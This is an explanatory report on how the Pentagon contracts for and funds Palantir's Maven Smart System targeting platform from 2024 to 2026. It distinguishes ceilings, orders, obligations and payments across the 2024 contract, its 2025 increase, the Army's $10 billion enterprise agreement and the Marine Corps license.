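# Pentagon Spending on Palantir's Maven Smart System, 2024–2026

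## What the Maven Smart System is and how the Pentagon pays for software

The Maven Smart System (MSS) is a software platform that the US military uses for intelligence, targeting and command. Palantir Technologies, an American data-analysis company, builds it and licenses it to the Pentagon. MSS grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to apply artificial intelligence to drone video. In May 2024 the Pentagon signed a five-year contract for the system worth up to $480 million. For fiscal year 2027 it has asked Congress for $2.3 billion for MSS and a companion system, the Joint Fires Network, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The $480 million is a limit on what the government may order, and the $2.3 billion is a request that Congress can cut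 or refuse, so neither figure measures actual spending.

Some recent documents about MSS refer to the "Department of War", a secondary name that the Trump administration gave the Department of Defense by executive order. The House passed a defense bill in July 2026 that would make it the legal name, according to AP's *House votes for Department of War renaming as part of an annual defense bill* (2026). In late October the name still had no basis in statute, according to EconoTimes' *Sean Parnell Urges Congress to Put 'Department of War' Name Into Law* (2026).

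### What the software does

MSS users work from a map that combines drone video, radar images, intercepted signals, written reports and the positions of friendly forces. These feeds used to sit in separate systems. US Central Command, the headquarters responsible for the Middle East, had connected its version to 179 data sources by 2024, a figure that CSIS takes from Katrina Manson, a journalist who published a book on Project Maven in 2026. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the project in its first years, has estimated that analysts without such tools spent about 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analyzing it.

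Computer-vision models, programs trained on labeled pictures to recognize objects, scan the imagery and draw a yellow box around anything that may be a target. An analyst then confirms or rejects each detection. The amount of checking depends on the analyst and the pace of the work. In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, Kraus (2026) relates one officer's account of rapidly agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." In Maven's first deployments, more than half of the detections were wrong, though the models have improved since.

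Once someone has confirmed a target, MSS helps find a weapon for it. Cameron Stanley, the head of the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), demonstrated the steps in public in March 2026. With a few clicks, the user turns an object on the map into a detection and moves it into a workflow. The software proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user can then order the strike and watch the result through the same feeds. Stanley said the job used to take eight or nine systems. A former senior defense official told DefenseScoop that the demonstration was an "extended Palantir commercial" that did not lay out the full scope of the platform (*DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition*, 2026).

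Newer versions of Maven add large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Palantir supplies them through its Artificial Intelligence Platform, which lets users ask questions about their own documents in plain English, build assistants for particular tasks, and speed up the paperwork for sharing intelligence with allies. Palantir buys the models from outside, at first from the AI company Anthropic. In 2026, after a dispute over limits on military use, the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Pentagon vendors must therefore stop using Anthropic's models in their Pentagon work, and Anthropic has challenged the label in court, CSIS reports.

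Officials and researchers classify MSS differently. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls it a decision-support system. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Marine Corps partners with Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2025) calls it a command-and-control platform, meaning that officers use it to direct forces. The broader label matters for the budget because the Pentagon now justifies its spending on MSS as part of Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), its effort to link sensors, commanders and weapons across all the services and with allies.

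MSS is also only one part of Maven. It is the platform on which people see and use the results of the program's other AI work, such as the models that recognize targets. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which produces intelligence from maps and imagery, runs its own program, called NGA Maven. That program generates detections and feeds them into several platforms, according to NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*. Funding for "Maven" may therefore cover the imagery models, Palantir's platform, or both.

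### Project Maven before 2024

In April 2017 Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, signed a memo creating the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, better known as Project Maven, and put Cukor in charge. The Pentagon was recording far more drone video than its analysts could watch. Cukor enlisted start-ups and large technology companies, including Google, and by the end of the year the team had algorithms running in Somalia. Kraus writes that the special operators there found the software useless at first and disconnected it.

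Google employees protested in 2018 when they learned of the company's role in the project, and Google decided not to renew its contract. Most accounts date its withdrawal to that year, but its algorithms kept supporting operations in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019.

Palantir joined Maven in 2018 as one of a few organizations, including the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, that Cukor asked to work on a platform for displaying Maven's data and detections. Palantir's prototype largely prevailed. Its role became public in December 2019, when The Next Web (2019) and other outlets picked up a Business Insider report. Probasco found that Palantir started as a subcontractor to ECS Federal, the firm that recruited and managed Maven's many suppliers, and later won a direct contract.

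The best-documented Palantir contract for Maven before 2024 dates from September 29, 2020. Palantir developed the Maven Smart System under this contract, which had a ceiling of $91,176,843.61. These details come from Army Contracting Command's *Justification Review Document for Limited Sources Justification* (2023), a heavily redacted paper explaining why the Army wanted to make a later purchase without competition. Palantir won the 2020 contract competitively and announced it as a $91.2 million, two-year research contract with the Army Research Laboratory.

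The later purchase covered five months of MSS licenses and support engineers, with an award planned for May 2023. The Army blacked out the price, but Poulson (2023) put it at $13 million in *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool*. The contracting officer argued that nobody else could fill the order, because Palantir had built MSS on its proprietary platform, for which it held more than 800 patents, and a substitute would take several years to develop. Although the government had paid for the system's development, the 2020 contract gave it no rights to the code Palantir had written, so it could use the system only by buying licenses. It kept its own data and could go on using the government-supplied AI models that Palantir had modified.

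Palantir held other AI contracts with the Army in these years. Palantir's *U.S. Army Research Lab Expands Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Contract* announced one worth $99.9 million over two years, which served the combatant commands, the headquarters that each cover a region or a function. Inside Defense reported awards of $229 million in 2022 and $250 million in 2023. Some of the money may have gone to Maven, but the contracts are described only as artificial intelligence work in general, so there is no basis for counting it. For comparison, all of Project Maven, including every contractor, received $230 million in fiscal 2021, and the Pentagon requested $247 million for fiscal 2022, according to Federal News Network.

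The Pentagon divided the project in 2022. Under the fiscal 2023 budget request, NGA was to take over the geospatial work, including the labeled data, algorithms and testing, its director said in remarks reported by Breaking Defense (2022). CDAO, then a new office, paid for the MSS licenses and managed the system's text-based functions. This arrangement lasted until March 2026, when the Pentagon ordered all oversight of MSS to move to CDAO.

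Because of this split, outsiders can add up much of what the Pentagon commits to Palantir's platform, but not what it commits to Maven as a whole. CDAO's license purchases appear in public contract notices. NGA's funds are in the intelligence budget, whose details the government does not publish, and Federal News Network could not establish how much the Pentagon wanted for Maven in fiscal 2023.

### From budget request to payment

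Each year the president sends Congress a budget request for the coming fiscal year, which runs from October 1 to September 30. The Pentagon's part draws on the Future Years Defense Program, an internal plan that covers the budget year and the four years after it. Figures for the later years are forecasts that the Pentagon revises annually.

The Pentagon can't spend the money it requests until Congress passes an appropriation, a law that lets an agency commit money for a stated purpose within a stated period. The defense authorization bill, which Congress passes separately, sets policy and approves programs but provides no money. When appropriations are late, Congress usually passes a continuing resolution, which holds spending at the previous year's level and generally blocks new projects. In 2022, a continuing resolution delayed the transfer of parts of Maven to the CDAO. "That's really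 the one thing that has prevented the whole transition," the office's deputy chief, Margaret Palmieri, said in *Pentagon's Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says* (Demarest, 2022). The late budget also pushed NGA's takeover back to January 2023, according to C4ISRNet's *Geospatial-intelligence agency making strides on Project Maven AI*.

Congress also divides appropriations by purpose, into what officials call "colors" of money. Research money develops a product, procurement money buys it, and operating money keeps it running. Software doesn't fit these categories well, because the same engineers may write, deliver and repair it in the same week. Project Maven was among the first programs to try a "colorless" software appropriation, which pays for all three purposes from one account.

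The Pentagon chose an indefinite-delivery, indefinite-quantity (IDIQ) contract for MSS. This type of contract sets the terms, the period and a ceiling on how much the government may order, but requires it to buy only a small minimum. The government buys through separate orders, each with its own contents and price. When an official signs an order and assigns appropriated funds to it, the government takes on an obligation, which is a legal commitment to pay. An order can be worth more than the amount obligated because the Pentagon often funds long orders in installments. The government pays as the company delivers and sends invoices.

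One office often signs a contract that another office pays for. Army Contracting Command signs the main MSS contract and CDAO funds it, according to HigherGov's *W911QX24D0012*, an entry in a commercial database of federal contracts. This is why press reports describe the same deal differently. Defense Daily's *CDAO Awards Palantir Production Contract For Maven Smart System* credits CDAO with the award, while *Pentagon Expands Use of Palantir AI in New Defense Contract*, an article on Military.com, calls it an Army contract.

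An invented example shows how far apart the figures can lie. Suppose that a Pentagon office wants mapping software for five years. At the end of the first year, its accounts look like this:

| Stage | Amount | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Budget request | $200 million | What the administration asked Congress to provide for the year |
| Appropriation | $150 million | What Congress provided |
| Contract ceiling | $500 million | The most the office may order over five years |
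| Order | $130 million | The price of the licenses it has ordered |
| Obligation | $110 million | The funds it has legally committed to that order so far |
| Payment | $100 million | The invoices the government has paid |

A newspaper could accurately report a $500 million contract even though the government has spent only $100 million. The office has not ordered anything against $370 million of that $500 million ceiling and may never do so. If it raised the ceiling to $900 million, the government would not pay the company anything more, and the company would have no claim to the additional $400 million. Adding the table's rows together would overstate spending even more, because the $1.19 billion total counts the same dollars several times between request and payment.

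The main MSS contract is also well below its ceiling. A HigherGov record last modified in September 2025 lists 23 percent of the ceiling as used. A ceiling can also understate what the government spends on a product, because it limits only one contract. For example, the Army planned to order the 2023 licenses through a standing Defense Department agreement for commercial software, separate from the contract under which Palantir had developed MSS.

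### What a program of record is

A program of record is an acquisition program that the Pentagon has formally approved, with its own budget line and its own place in the Future Years Defense Program. Virginia Burger, an analyst at the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight, called this status "as permanent a position as a program can get" in the Pentagon (DefenseScoop, *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2*, 2026).

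Congress still decides every year how much to appropriate and can cut or end a program of record, so Military.com's article goes too far in describing the designation as "ensuring continued funding". With the designation, officials who want to stop paying have to take the money out of an existing plan, whereas before, the program's supporters had to find the money.

For years, MSS was funded through less secure arrangements. A prototype agreement pays a company to find out whether something works but guarantees nothing afterwards. Probasco found that early development of MSS relied mostly on temporary, experimental funding, without an experienced program office. Some companies worked on it before they had a signed contract, and some did so at a loss. The 2023 purchase was a different kind of stopgap, because an office that buys a license for a few months or a year has to find the money again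 when the license runs out.

The 2024 contract moved MSS from prototype to production, meaning the government was now buying a working product for wide use. It did not make MSS a program of record. The Pentagon can buy a product in quantity for years without giving it a budget line, but the military services tend to treat such a product as provisional. Probasco told DefenseScoop that the services do not really take on tasks such as training and maintenance until they see that a product is a program of record.

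NGA's part of Project Maven became a program of record in 2023. Reports from that time that "Maven" had gained this status are correct, but they do not refer to Palantir's platform, MSS. In a March 2026 memo, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that MSS be given the same status.

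## 2024: the first $480 million contract and its orders

In 2024 the Pentagon signed three agreements with Palantir for MSS. Their limits add up to $612.8 million, most of which the Pentagon had not yet ordered when it signed them.

| Agreement | Limit | What it pays for | How Palantir got it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract W911QX-24-D-0012, May 2024 | $480 million | MSS for combatant commands and the Joint Staff | Follow-on to a prototype, without competition |
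| Prototype agreement, May 2024 | $33 million | Connecting other developers' software to the same data | CDAO's Tradewinds marketplace |
| Contract W911QX-24-D-0026, September 2024 | $99.8 million | MSS for the military services | Commercial solutions opening, a simplified procedure |

### The award of May 29

The Department of Defense's *Contracts For May. 29, 2024* (2024) announced the largest agreement, a $480 million firm-fixed-price contract with Palantir USG, the subsidiary that sells to the US government. The contract had an estimated completion date of May 28, 2029, and the contracting office was Army Contracting Command at Aberdeen Proving Ground, Maryland. The announcement did not mention CDAO, the commands that would use the software, or the size of the first order.

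The Pentagon also reported no amount obligated on the day of the award, writing only that it would determine funding "with each order". For several other contracts in the same list, it reported money obligated at signing. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, for example, immediately obligated $500,000 on a group of IDIQ contracts with a shared ceiling of $4 billion, which covered the guaranteed minimum of $50,000 on each of ten contracts.

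HigherGov lists May 28, 2029, as the last day on which the Pentagon can place an order. It also lists a limit of $480 million on any single order, so one order could in principle have used the whole ceiling. Defense One's *Pentagon bets $480m on AI-fueled intel platform* (2024) mentions an "expected competition in May 2029". This is almost certainly a slip for "completion", since the Pentagon's announcement contains no promise to invite other bidders at that point.

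Under a firm-fixed-price contract, the Pentagon and Palantir agree on the price of each order in advance. Palantir absorbs any unexpected costs and keeps any savings, but it could still charge the Pentagon more for the next order.

The Pentagon solicited one bid for the contract and received one. It had formally determined that only Palantir could meet its requirements, according to Breaking Defense's *New contract expands Maven AI's users 'from hundreds to thousands' worldwide* (2024).

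Army Contracting Command signed the contract through its office in Adelphi, Maryland, which had also handled the 2023 license purchase. CDAO funded the contract and was the customer, since it ran the effort to spread MSS across the commands. HigherGov lists the award under the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the staff of the Pentagon's civilian leadership, because CDAO is part of that office.

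### The $153 million order

The size of the first order comes from Palantir, which announced on May 30 that the contract would start with $153 million for "certain Combatant Commands and the Joint Staff". The Joint Staff supports the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, the country's most senior military officer. Shannon Clark, Palantir's head of defense growth, told reporters that the money would go toward software licenses and that the order would begin on June 1. DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands poised to scale targeting capabilities via Palantir's Maven system* lists the five commands it covered:

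- Central Command
- European Command
- Indo-Pacific Command
- Northern Command, together with NORAD, the US-Canadian air defense command
- Transportation Command, which moves troops and supplies worldwide

All five and the Joint Staff already had the prototype, which Palantir had supplied since 2021, but only to a small group at each headquarters. The new order removed the limit on users, and Clark expected their number to grow "from hundreds to thousands". The Pentagon was buying access for whole organizations at a fixed price, so more users should not have raised the license bill. Its costs would rise when it added organizations or functions.

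The first order used 32 percent of the contract's ceiling and left $327 million. Spread evenly over five years, the ceiling would have allowed $96 million a year, so the order used about 19 months' worth. The Pentagon later enlarged the order. By September 2025, it had obligated $292.7 million under the order, almost twice the original price, according to Voidly (2026), a website that republishes federal spending records. The Pentagon had raised the contract's ceiling in May 2025.

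The Pentagon could use the rest of the original $480 million to add commands and capabilities. Clark would not speak for the military but suggested Space Command and Strategic Command, which is responsible for nuclear forces, as "a logical leap". Defense One reported that the goal was to bring in every combatant command.

Andrew Locke, who runs Palantir's Pentagon business, said commanders typically learned where their own forces were from PowerPoint briefings, which their staffs updated every 12 or 24 hours. MSS shows those positions on its map instead. Clark said new users could start immediately because Palantir had spent a decade connecting the department's data. These are a vendor's claims about its own product, but they help explain how a single order could cover so many users at once. The system already existed, so the Pentagon could pay for wider access without waiting for a new one.

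### Prototype or production

In its announcement, the Pentagon called the purchase the "Maven Smart System prototype", while Palantir called it "a production contract". Both labels have a basis in the government's description of the contract, reproduced by HigherGov, which covers "production of the maven smart system" and the development of a prototype user interface.

The contract has the industry code for research and development, and Voidly's copy of the spending record lists the first order as "User Interface/User Experience (UI/UX) Prototype", although Clark said the order would pay for licenses. These labels could lead readers to conclude that the Pentagon had put $480 million into an experiment.

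Other evidence suggests that the Pentagon was buying working software. A senior defense official cited MSS to reporters as an example of a mature application for which the Pentagon was buying enterprise licenses, according to Defense Daily. The end of the user limit is consistent with this, because the Pentagon would have had little reason to open an unproven prototype to thousands of people. When it raised the contract's ceiling in 2025, it described the contract as one for "software licenses". Neither the Pentagon nor Palantir has said how much of the $153 million first order paid for the experimental interface work.

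The Pentagon often pays for prototypes through "other transactions", agreements that are exempt from most federal purchasing rules. If it chose the company competitively and the prototype succeeded, the law allows it to buy the finished product from the same company without inviting other bids. The government describes the MSS contract as a "production follow-on" to a successful agreement of this type, and HigherGov's record lists that status as the reason the contract was not opened to competition. The prototype's success thus allowed the Pentagon to move from a few hundred users to a $480 million contract without considering rival products.

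The label also determines which rules apply. The 2024 contract falls under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's standard purchasing rules, unlike the earlier prototype agreement. Clark called MSS "commercial software", but according to HigherGov the Army did not use the procedures for buying commercial items.

### The $33 million agreement for other developers' software

On May 30 CDAO announced a $33 million other transaction agreement with Palantir. It pays Palantir to connect software from other companies and government developers to the data environment that MSS uses. Breaking Defense added the two awards to reach a maximum of $513 million, but the $33 million agreement is a separate legal instrument and does not count against the $480 million ceiling.

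CDAO made this award through its Tradewinds Solutions Marketplace, where companies submit five-minute video pitches for CDAO to assess. Once CDAO accepts a pitch, any Pentagon office with access to the marketplace can contract with the company without running another competition. Quentin McCoy, CDAO's procurement director, said Palantir received its award in 30 days, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Pentagon's AI office awards Palantir a contract to create a data-sharing ecosystem* (2024).

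Both May awards were part of a plan called Open DAGIR (Open Data and Applications Government-owned Interoperable Repositories). CDAO set it out in the Department of Defense's *CDAO Announces New Approach to Scaling Data, Analytics and AI Capabilities*. Under the plan, the government owns the data, Palantir runs the infrastructure that stores and processes it, and other companies get access to build applications. CDAO hoped this arrangement would keep it from depending on one contractor for every new function.

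CDAO can buy an application for an urgent problem through an other transaction and drop it when the problem has passed. If the application proves useful in the long term, CDAO can move it "into the IDIQ itself, integrated with the Palantir stack", a senior defense official said in Breaking Defense's *Open DAGIR* (2024). The official told reporters that about $50 million was available for the urgent applications.

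Clark told reporters that Palantir would add other firms' AI tools to MSS as part of the main contract (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). Some orders under the $480 million contract could therefore pay for software that other companies wrote, and Palantir would not necessarily keep all of the money that the Pentagon paid.

Breaking Defense inferred that the plan would in theory let the Pentagon replace Palantir as operator of the data infrastructure, supplier of MSS, or both. Government ownership of the data would make that easier, because a successor could use the same records. But the government had no rights to Palantir's code under the 2020 contract, and neither CDAO nor Palantir announced a change to that in 2024. A successor would still have to bring its own platform and persuade the commands to switch to it.

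CDAO gave a team of specialists six weeks from June 1 to work out how other companies could build on Palantir's technology without losing control of their own intellectual property. By January 2025 it had created ways for outside software to join the MSS data environment, according to ExecutiveGov.

### The September contract for the military services

The May order covered the joint headquarters that direct operations, but not the military services, which recruit, train and equip the forces. On September 18, 2024, the Army awarded Palantir another contract, which opened MSS to the Army, Navy, Air Force, Marine Corps and Space Force. Palantir (2024) announced that the contract was worth up to $99,804,561 over five years. It pays for user licenses, support and some hardware, according to the Pentagon notice that Defense Daily reproduced.

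Palantir named the Army Research Laboratory as the buyer, but any of the services could acquire MSS through the laboratory's contract, as Clark explained to Maher (2024) in *Army awards Palantir $99.8M to deliver Maven Smart System prototype across services*. Palantir's announcement also described MSS as part of NGA's Maven infrastructure, whereas in May the company had presented the same software as a purchase by CDAO. The change reflects the division of Maven between the two agencies in 2022.

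The September contract has its own number and limit and is outside the $480 million ceiling. The May contract followed from a prototype, whereas the Army awarded this one through a commercial solutions opening, according to HigherGov's *Tradewinds Maven Smart System (MSS)* (2024). The Pentagon uses such openings to buy innovative commercial technology under simplified rules, as Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Taps Palantir for Accelerated Commercial Procurement* (2026) explains.

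The two contracts are also accounted for separately. In 2025, the Pentagon raised the ceiling of the May contract by $795 million, from $480 million to $1.275 billion. If the September contract had added its $99.8 million to the same ceiling, the new total would have been almost $1.375 billion. *Pentagon surges Palantir Maven Smart System contract spending to more than $1B* (Maher, 2025) also calls the September contract "separate".

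Orders under the September contract also do not count toward the $480 million. An early entry on *Army Award*, a page in Federal Compass' commercial contract database, shows $20 million obligated, a fifth of the September contract's own limit. By September 2025 the figure had reached $70.7 million, or 71 percent, according to Voidly. The Federal Compass entry also lists 999 offers received, but that number is probably a placeholder and is not evidence that hundreds of companies competed to supply MSS.

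The September contract is easy to confuse with another Army contract with Palantir, W911QX-24-D-0024, which is worth almost the same amount ($99,164,685) and has a number two lower. The other contract pays for research on "User Centered Machine Learning", according to the notice reproduced by Defense Daily. The notice does not mention Maven, so the contract does not belong in a count of money for MSS.

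## 2025: a higher Maven ceiling and the Army's $10 billion agreement

On May 20, 2025, a year into the main MSS contract, the Army raised the contract's ceiling from $480 million to $1.275 billion. On July 31 it signed a broader agreement with Palantir, under which the Army and other Pentagon agencies can buy up to $10 billion of the company's software, including MSS, over ten years. In November CDAO ordered $252.5 million of MSS through this agreement rather than the main MSS contract.

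### The increase of May 2025

The Army added the $795 million by modifying the existing contract, so it did not invite other bids. The Pentagon announced the change on May 21 and left the contract's end date at May 28, 2029, according to the notice that HigherGov reproduces. As in 2024, it put off all funding decisions until it placed orders.

In DefenseScoop's *‘Growing demand’ sparks DOD to raise Palantir’s Maven contract*, officials gave two reasons for the increase. A defense official said that the combatant commands were increasingly using MSS to direct operations, and that CDAO and the Army wanted enough capacity for them and for other parts of the Pentagon. An Army official said that laying the groundwork in advance would let the military get licenses faster when it needed them, and added, "No acquisition decisions have been made."

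The first official spoke mainly of the combatant commands, for which the Pentagon had signed the contract in 2024. The Army official instead said the higher ceiling was meant "to support Army readiness", although the Army and the other services already had a separate MSS contract, signed in September 2024. Neither official explained whether Army units would now get licenses through the larger contract.

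The Pentagon announced that it might buy far more Maven licenses over the next four years but did not say who would use them. When DefenseScoop asked which units or commands would get them first, a Pentagon spokesperson referred its questions to the Army. An Army official referred that question back to the Pentagon, which gave no further details. Palantir declined to comment.

### What the higher ceiling allowed

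When orders under an IDIQ contract reach its ceiling, contracting officers have to stop buying until they raise the ceiling or sign another contract. Either can take months, and for a product with a single supplier they must also justify buying without competition. The Army completed this work and raised the ceiling before the commands asked for more licenses.

The increase provided no money, and CDAO could let the contract run out in 2029 without ordering anything more. Maher reported the change under a headline about a surge in Pentagon "contract spending" to more than $1 billion, but only the spending limit had risen.

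According to HigherGov, the Pentagon had placed orders worth $328.9 million under the contract by September 2025. That would have left $151 million under the original $480 million ceiling. The orders covered only the first two years of the contract, to the end date of May 31, 2026, that Voidly lists, and averaged about $164 million a year. At that pace, the Pentagon would have reached the original ceiling in the spring of 2027, with two years of the contract left.

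The new ceiling also left room for growth. Spending $164 million a year for five years would total about $820 million, well short of $1.275 billion. After the first two years, the Pentagon could spend an average of $315 million a year on MSS under this contract, almost twice its earlier rate. The $315 million figure is a calculation rather than a published plan, but it is consistent with officials' explanation that they set the ceiling for demand they expected but had not yet seen.

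HigherGov still lists $480 million as the most the Pentagon can spend on a single order, so the Pentagon would now need at least three orders to reach the contract's ceiling.

### The Army's agreement with Palantir

The Army uses Palantir's software for much more than targeting, and different offices had bought it separately over the years. By 2025 the Army had 15 prime contracts and 60 "related contracts" for the software, and it announced that a single enterprise agreement would replace all 75 (U.S. Army, 2025). Palantir was a subcontractor on some of the old contracts, so the Army was buying its software through another company.

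Army Contracting Command's office at Rock Island Arsenal, Illinois, signed the agreement (W519TC-25-D-0039), a firm-fixed-price contract with an estimated completion date of July 31, 2035. The Army solicited bids online and received one, according to the Defense Department's *Contracts For Aug. 1, 2025* (2025). The same list includes a larger agreement, a 20-year umbrella contract with the arms manufacturer RTX for up to $50 billion. The Army agreement had the highest cap of any known Palantir contract, according to Axios' *Palantir's $10 billion Army contract continues its D.C. win streak*, which also notes that Palantir successfully sued the Army in 2016.

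The agreement is an IDIQ contract like the one for MSS, but it covers more products and buyers. The terms below come from the Army's announcement and HigherGov's entries on the MSS contract and the Army agreement (*W519TC25D0039*).

| | Main MSS contract | Army enterprise agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | May 2024 | July 2025 |
| Ceiling | $1.275 billion since May 2025 | $10 billion |
| Last day for orders | May 28, 2029 | July 31, 2035 |
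| What it covers | MSS | Palantir's commercial products |
| Who may order | One agency | The Army and other Pentagon agencies |
| Largest single order | $480 million | $1 billion |
| Competition | None | None |

An office buying through the agreement chooses from a list of products at prices the Army has already negotiated. *Smarter Acquisition* (Lynch, 2026), an article published by Army Contracting Command, explains that the office can place its order as soon as it has picked Palantir in a competition or obtained approval to buy without one. The Army charges other offices no fee for using the agreement.

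The Army gave its reasons in a pre-award notice, reproduced on the procurement site BidNet Direct. Each of the roughly 75 purchases needed its own solicitation, negotiations, modifications and renewals, and separate program offices often handled them independently. In Defense One's *The Army’s giant data deal with Palantir is a harbinger* (2025), Danielle Moyer, an executive director at Army Contracting Command, asked whether the Army had "bought the same thing more than once", perhaps at a different price.

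Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, told reporters that work on the agreement began in November 2024. He said Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's 2025 memo on buying software had since been a "catalyst" for some companies to rethink their contracts with the government. Four months before the Palantir award, the Army had canceled plans for a $10 billion software development contract. Bloomberg Government's *Palantir Deal Shifts Army IT Buying Strategy* (2025) described the timing as a sign of a deliberate shift in how the Army buys information technology.

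To justify the lack of competition, the Army wrote that "only Palantir can directly provide the full suite of their commercial solutions" while holding the security approvals needed at every level of classification. This claim is close to true by definition, and while it rules out resellers of Palantir's products, it doesn't address whether another company could supply software that does the same job. The Army answered that Palantir had won the earlier contracts in competition and that the agreement would not replace competition for any future program. It also promised to reassess the consolidation every 18 to 24 months, so the first review is due between January and July 2027.

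### Savings and commitments

In its announcement, the Army promised "significant cost efficiencies" but gave no dollar figure. It expected to save money by getting larger discounts as it bought more, no longer paying the fees that resellers and prime contractors add to Palantir's prices, and reducing staff time on paperwork.

By March 2026 the Army had replaced 118 separate contracts with 14 enterprise contracts, including Palantir's. Lynch wrote that month that these efforts could save up to $5.3 billion over the life of the initial agreements, but did not divide the sum among them or explain what the Army had compared its new prices with. The estimate therefore doesn't show how much the Army will save on the Palantir agreement, or on MSS in particular. Volume discounts also lower the price of each license without necessarily lowering the total bill, since the Army gets the largest discounts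 by buying more.

The $10 billion is a ceiling. The Army called it the contract's maximum potential value, "not any specific obligations or commitments". Dastin (2025) likewise reported in *US Army pools contracts into up to $10 billion Palantir deal* that the deal did not commit the Army to any new purchases. Neither the Army's announcement nor the Pentagon's contract notice gave the amount of the guaranteed minimum purchase. This omission soon mattered little, because HigherGov listed $13.8 million in obligations under the agreement within three weeks of the award.

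### Which contract the Pentagon uses for MSS

The Army's announcement did not mention MSS. Garciga named the Army's intelligence data platform, the Vantage data system and "much smaller projects" as examples of what the Army would buy. A reader in August 2025 could reasonably have concluded that Maven would stay on its own contract, whose ceiling the Army had more than doubled ten weeks before the new agreement.

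Later orders show that the Pentagon has bought MSS through both. On November 21, 2025, it placed a $252.5 million order under the Army agreement, according to Federal Compass' *CONSOLIDATED ENTERPRISE AGREEMENT FOR PALANTIR USG INC'S COMMERCIAL SOLUTIONS*. Its description in federal spending records, copied in Voidly's *PALANTIR USG INC — Department of Defense* (2026), begins "CDAO MSS task order". By March 24, 2026, the Pentagon had increased the amount obligated to $270.1 million. The order runs until May 31, 2029.

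This order made up 61 percent of the $414.1 million that Federal Compass had recorded under the agreement by about the end of 2025. The next largest order, worth $52 million, was for the Army's Forces Command. In its first five months, then, the Army agreement served mainly to buy Maven for CDAO, an office outside the Army.

The dates suggest that CDAO meant the new order to replace the old one. CDAO's first order under the 2024 contract was due to end on May 31, 2026, and the new order ends three years later to the day. The record of the old order, which Voidly retrieved in June 2026, lists no action after September 15, 2025, two months before CDAO began using the Army agreement. CDAO has not publicly explained the move. The Army agreement offered it negotiated discounts, and the Army had designed the agreement to absorb Palantir's existing contracts.

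If CDAO keeps buying this way, most of the ceiling raised in May 2025 will go unused. HigherGov had recorded $328.9 million in orders by that September, less than the original $480 million ceiling, so the Pentagon had not yet drawn on any of the additional $795 million. It can still do so until May 2029, when ordering under the 2024 contract ends. But the Maven contract and the Army agreement now partly cover the same future purchases, so adding their ceilings together to estimate the value of Maven would count those purchases twice.

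The contract whose ceiling passed $1 billion in May 2025 had covered MSS since it was signed in May 2024, as its title and both Pentagon notices show. CSIS, however, writes that MSS work was "added to that specific contract in fall 2025". It may have meant the November order, which brought MSS into a different contract, the Army agreement.

Maven spending now goes through the Army agreement, as smaller orders show. In January 2026 the Army placed a one-year order labeled "Maven Smart System (MSS)" and worth up to $3.2 million, listed in HigherGov's *W519TC25D0039-W519TC26F0043*. In March it paid $188,093 for Palantir staff to support the Fifth Corps' MSS users at Fort Knox, Kentucky, for about seven months, according to Govly's *Palantir USG Delivery Order for MSS Field Service Support at Fort Knox*.

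Many other orders under the agreement are unrelated to Maven. The Army ordered up to $68.9 million of Vantage in December 2025, HigherGov reports. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the Pentagon's networks, bought licenses to try out Palantir's platform for its financial operations, according to HigherGov's *W519TC25D0039-W9128Z25FA010*. The $10 billion therefore covers more than Maven, even though Maven was the largest purchase in the agreement's first months.

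The public descriptions of some orders don't identify what the Pentagon bought. For example, HigherGov's *W519TC25D0039-W519TC25F0331* lists the Forces Command order only as "FORSCOM Task Order 1", at just under $10 million in August 2025. The order had grown to $52 million in Federal Compass's later list. Forces Command prepares Army units for deployment, so it could have a use for MSS, but it could equally have bought other Palantir products. Counting only the orders that name MSS therefore gives a minimum for the Pentagon's MSS purchases through the agreement.

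### The Marine Corps license

The Marine Corps closed a deal for its own MSS license on August 15, 2025. It announced the deal on September 10, so some accounts date the purchase to September. It partnered with CDAO, the Army Research Laboratory and the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that helps the military buy commercial technology.

I Marine Expeditionary Force, a large combat formation based in California, made the request in an urgent statement of need for an AI-enabled command-and-control platform. The Marine Corps approved a solution for the whole service in March 2025 and later said it had signed the contract within five months of receiving a request from its operating forces. Those five months appear to run from the March approval, because the original statement of need dates from 2024, according to the Corps' *ANNOUNCEMENT OF MAVEN SMART SYSTEM LICENSING FOR MARINE CORPS*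 (2025), a message to all units.

Before the purchase, a limited number of users in each of the three Marine expeditionary forces had tested MSS in an extended evaluation. Marines had also used it in exercises, including one in which I Marine Expeditionary Force qualified as a joint task force headquarters. The Corps chose MSS partly because several combatant commands already used it as their standard system for coordinating strikes. CDAO's purchases for the commands thus helped create demand among the services whose forces those commands direct.

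The Corps told units that the license covers everyone in the listed organizations who has an account on SIPRNet, the military's network for information classified up to secret. Those organizations include headquarters, the three expeditionary forces, special operations, training and logistics. The Marine Forces Reserve is left for a later stage. The Corps' press release was less precise, saying that the contract gave access to "all Marines".

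The license also doesn't fully cover the top Marine headquarters that serve under the combatant commands. They generally get MSS through those commands, whose licenses CDAO pays for. Even if the Corps published the price of its own license, that figure would therefore not include everything the Pentagon pays for Marines to use MSS.

The Corps has not published the price. Its announcement gives no amount or contract number, and DefenseScoop's *Marine Corps releases new guidance on Maven Smart System rollout* (2025) reported that the value had not been disclosed.

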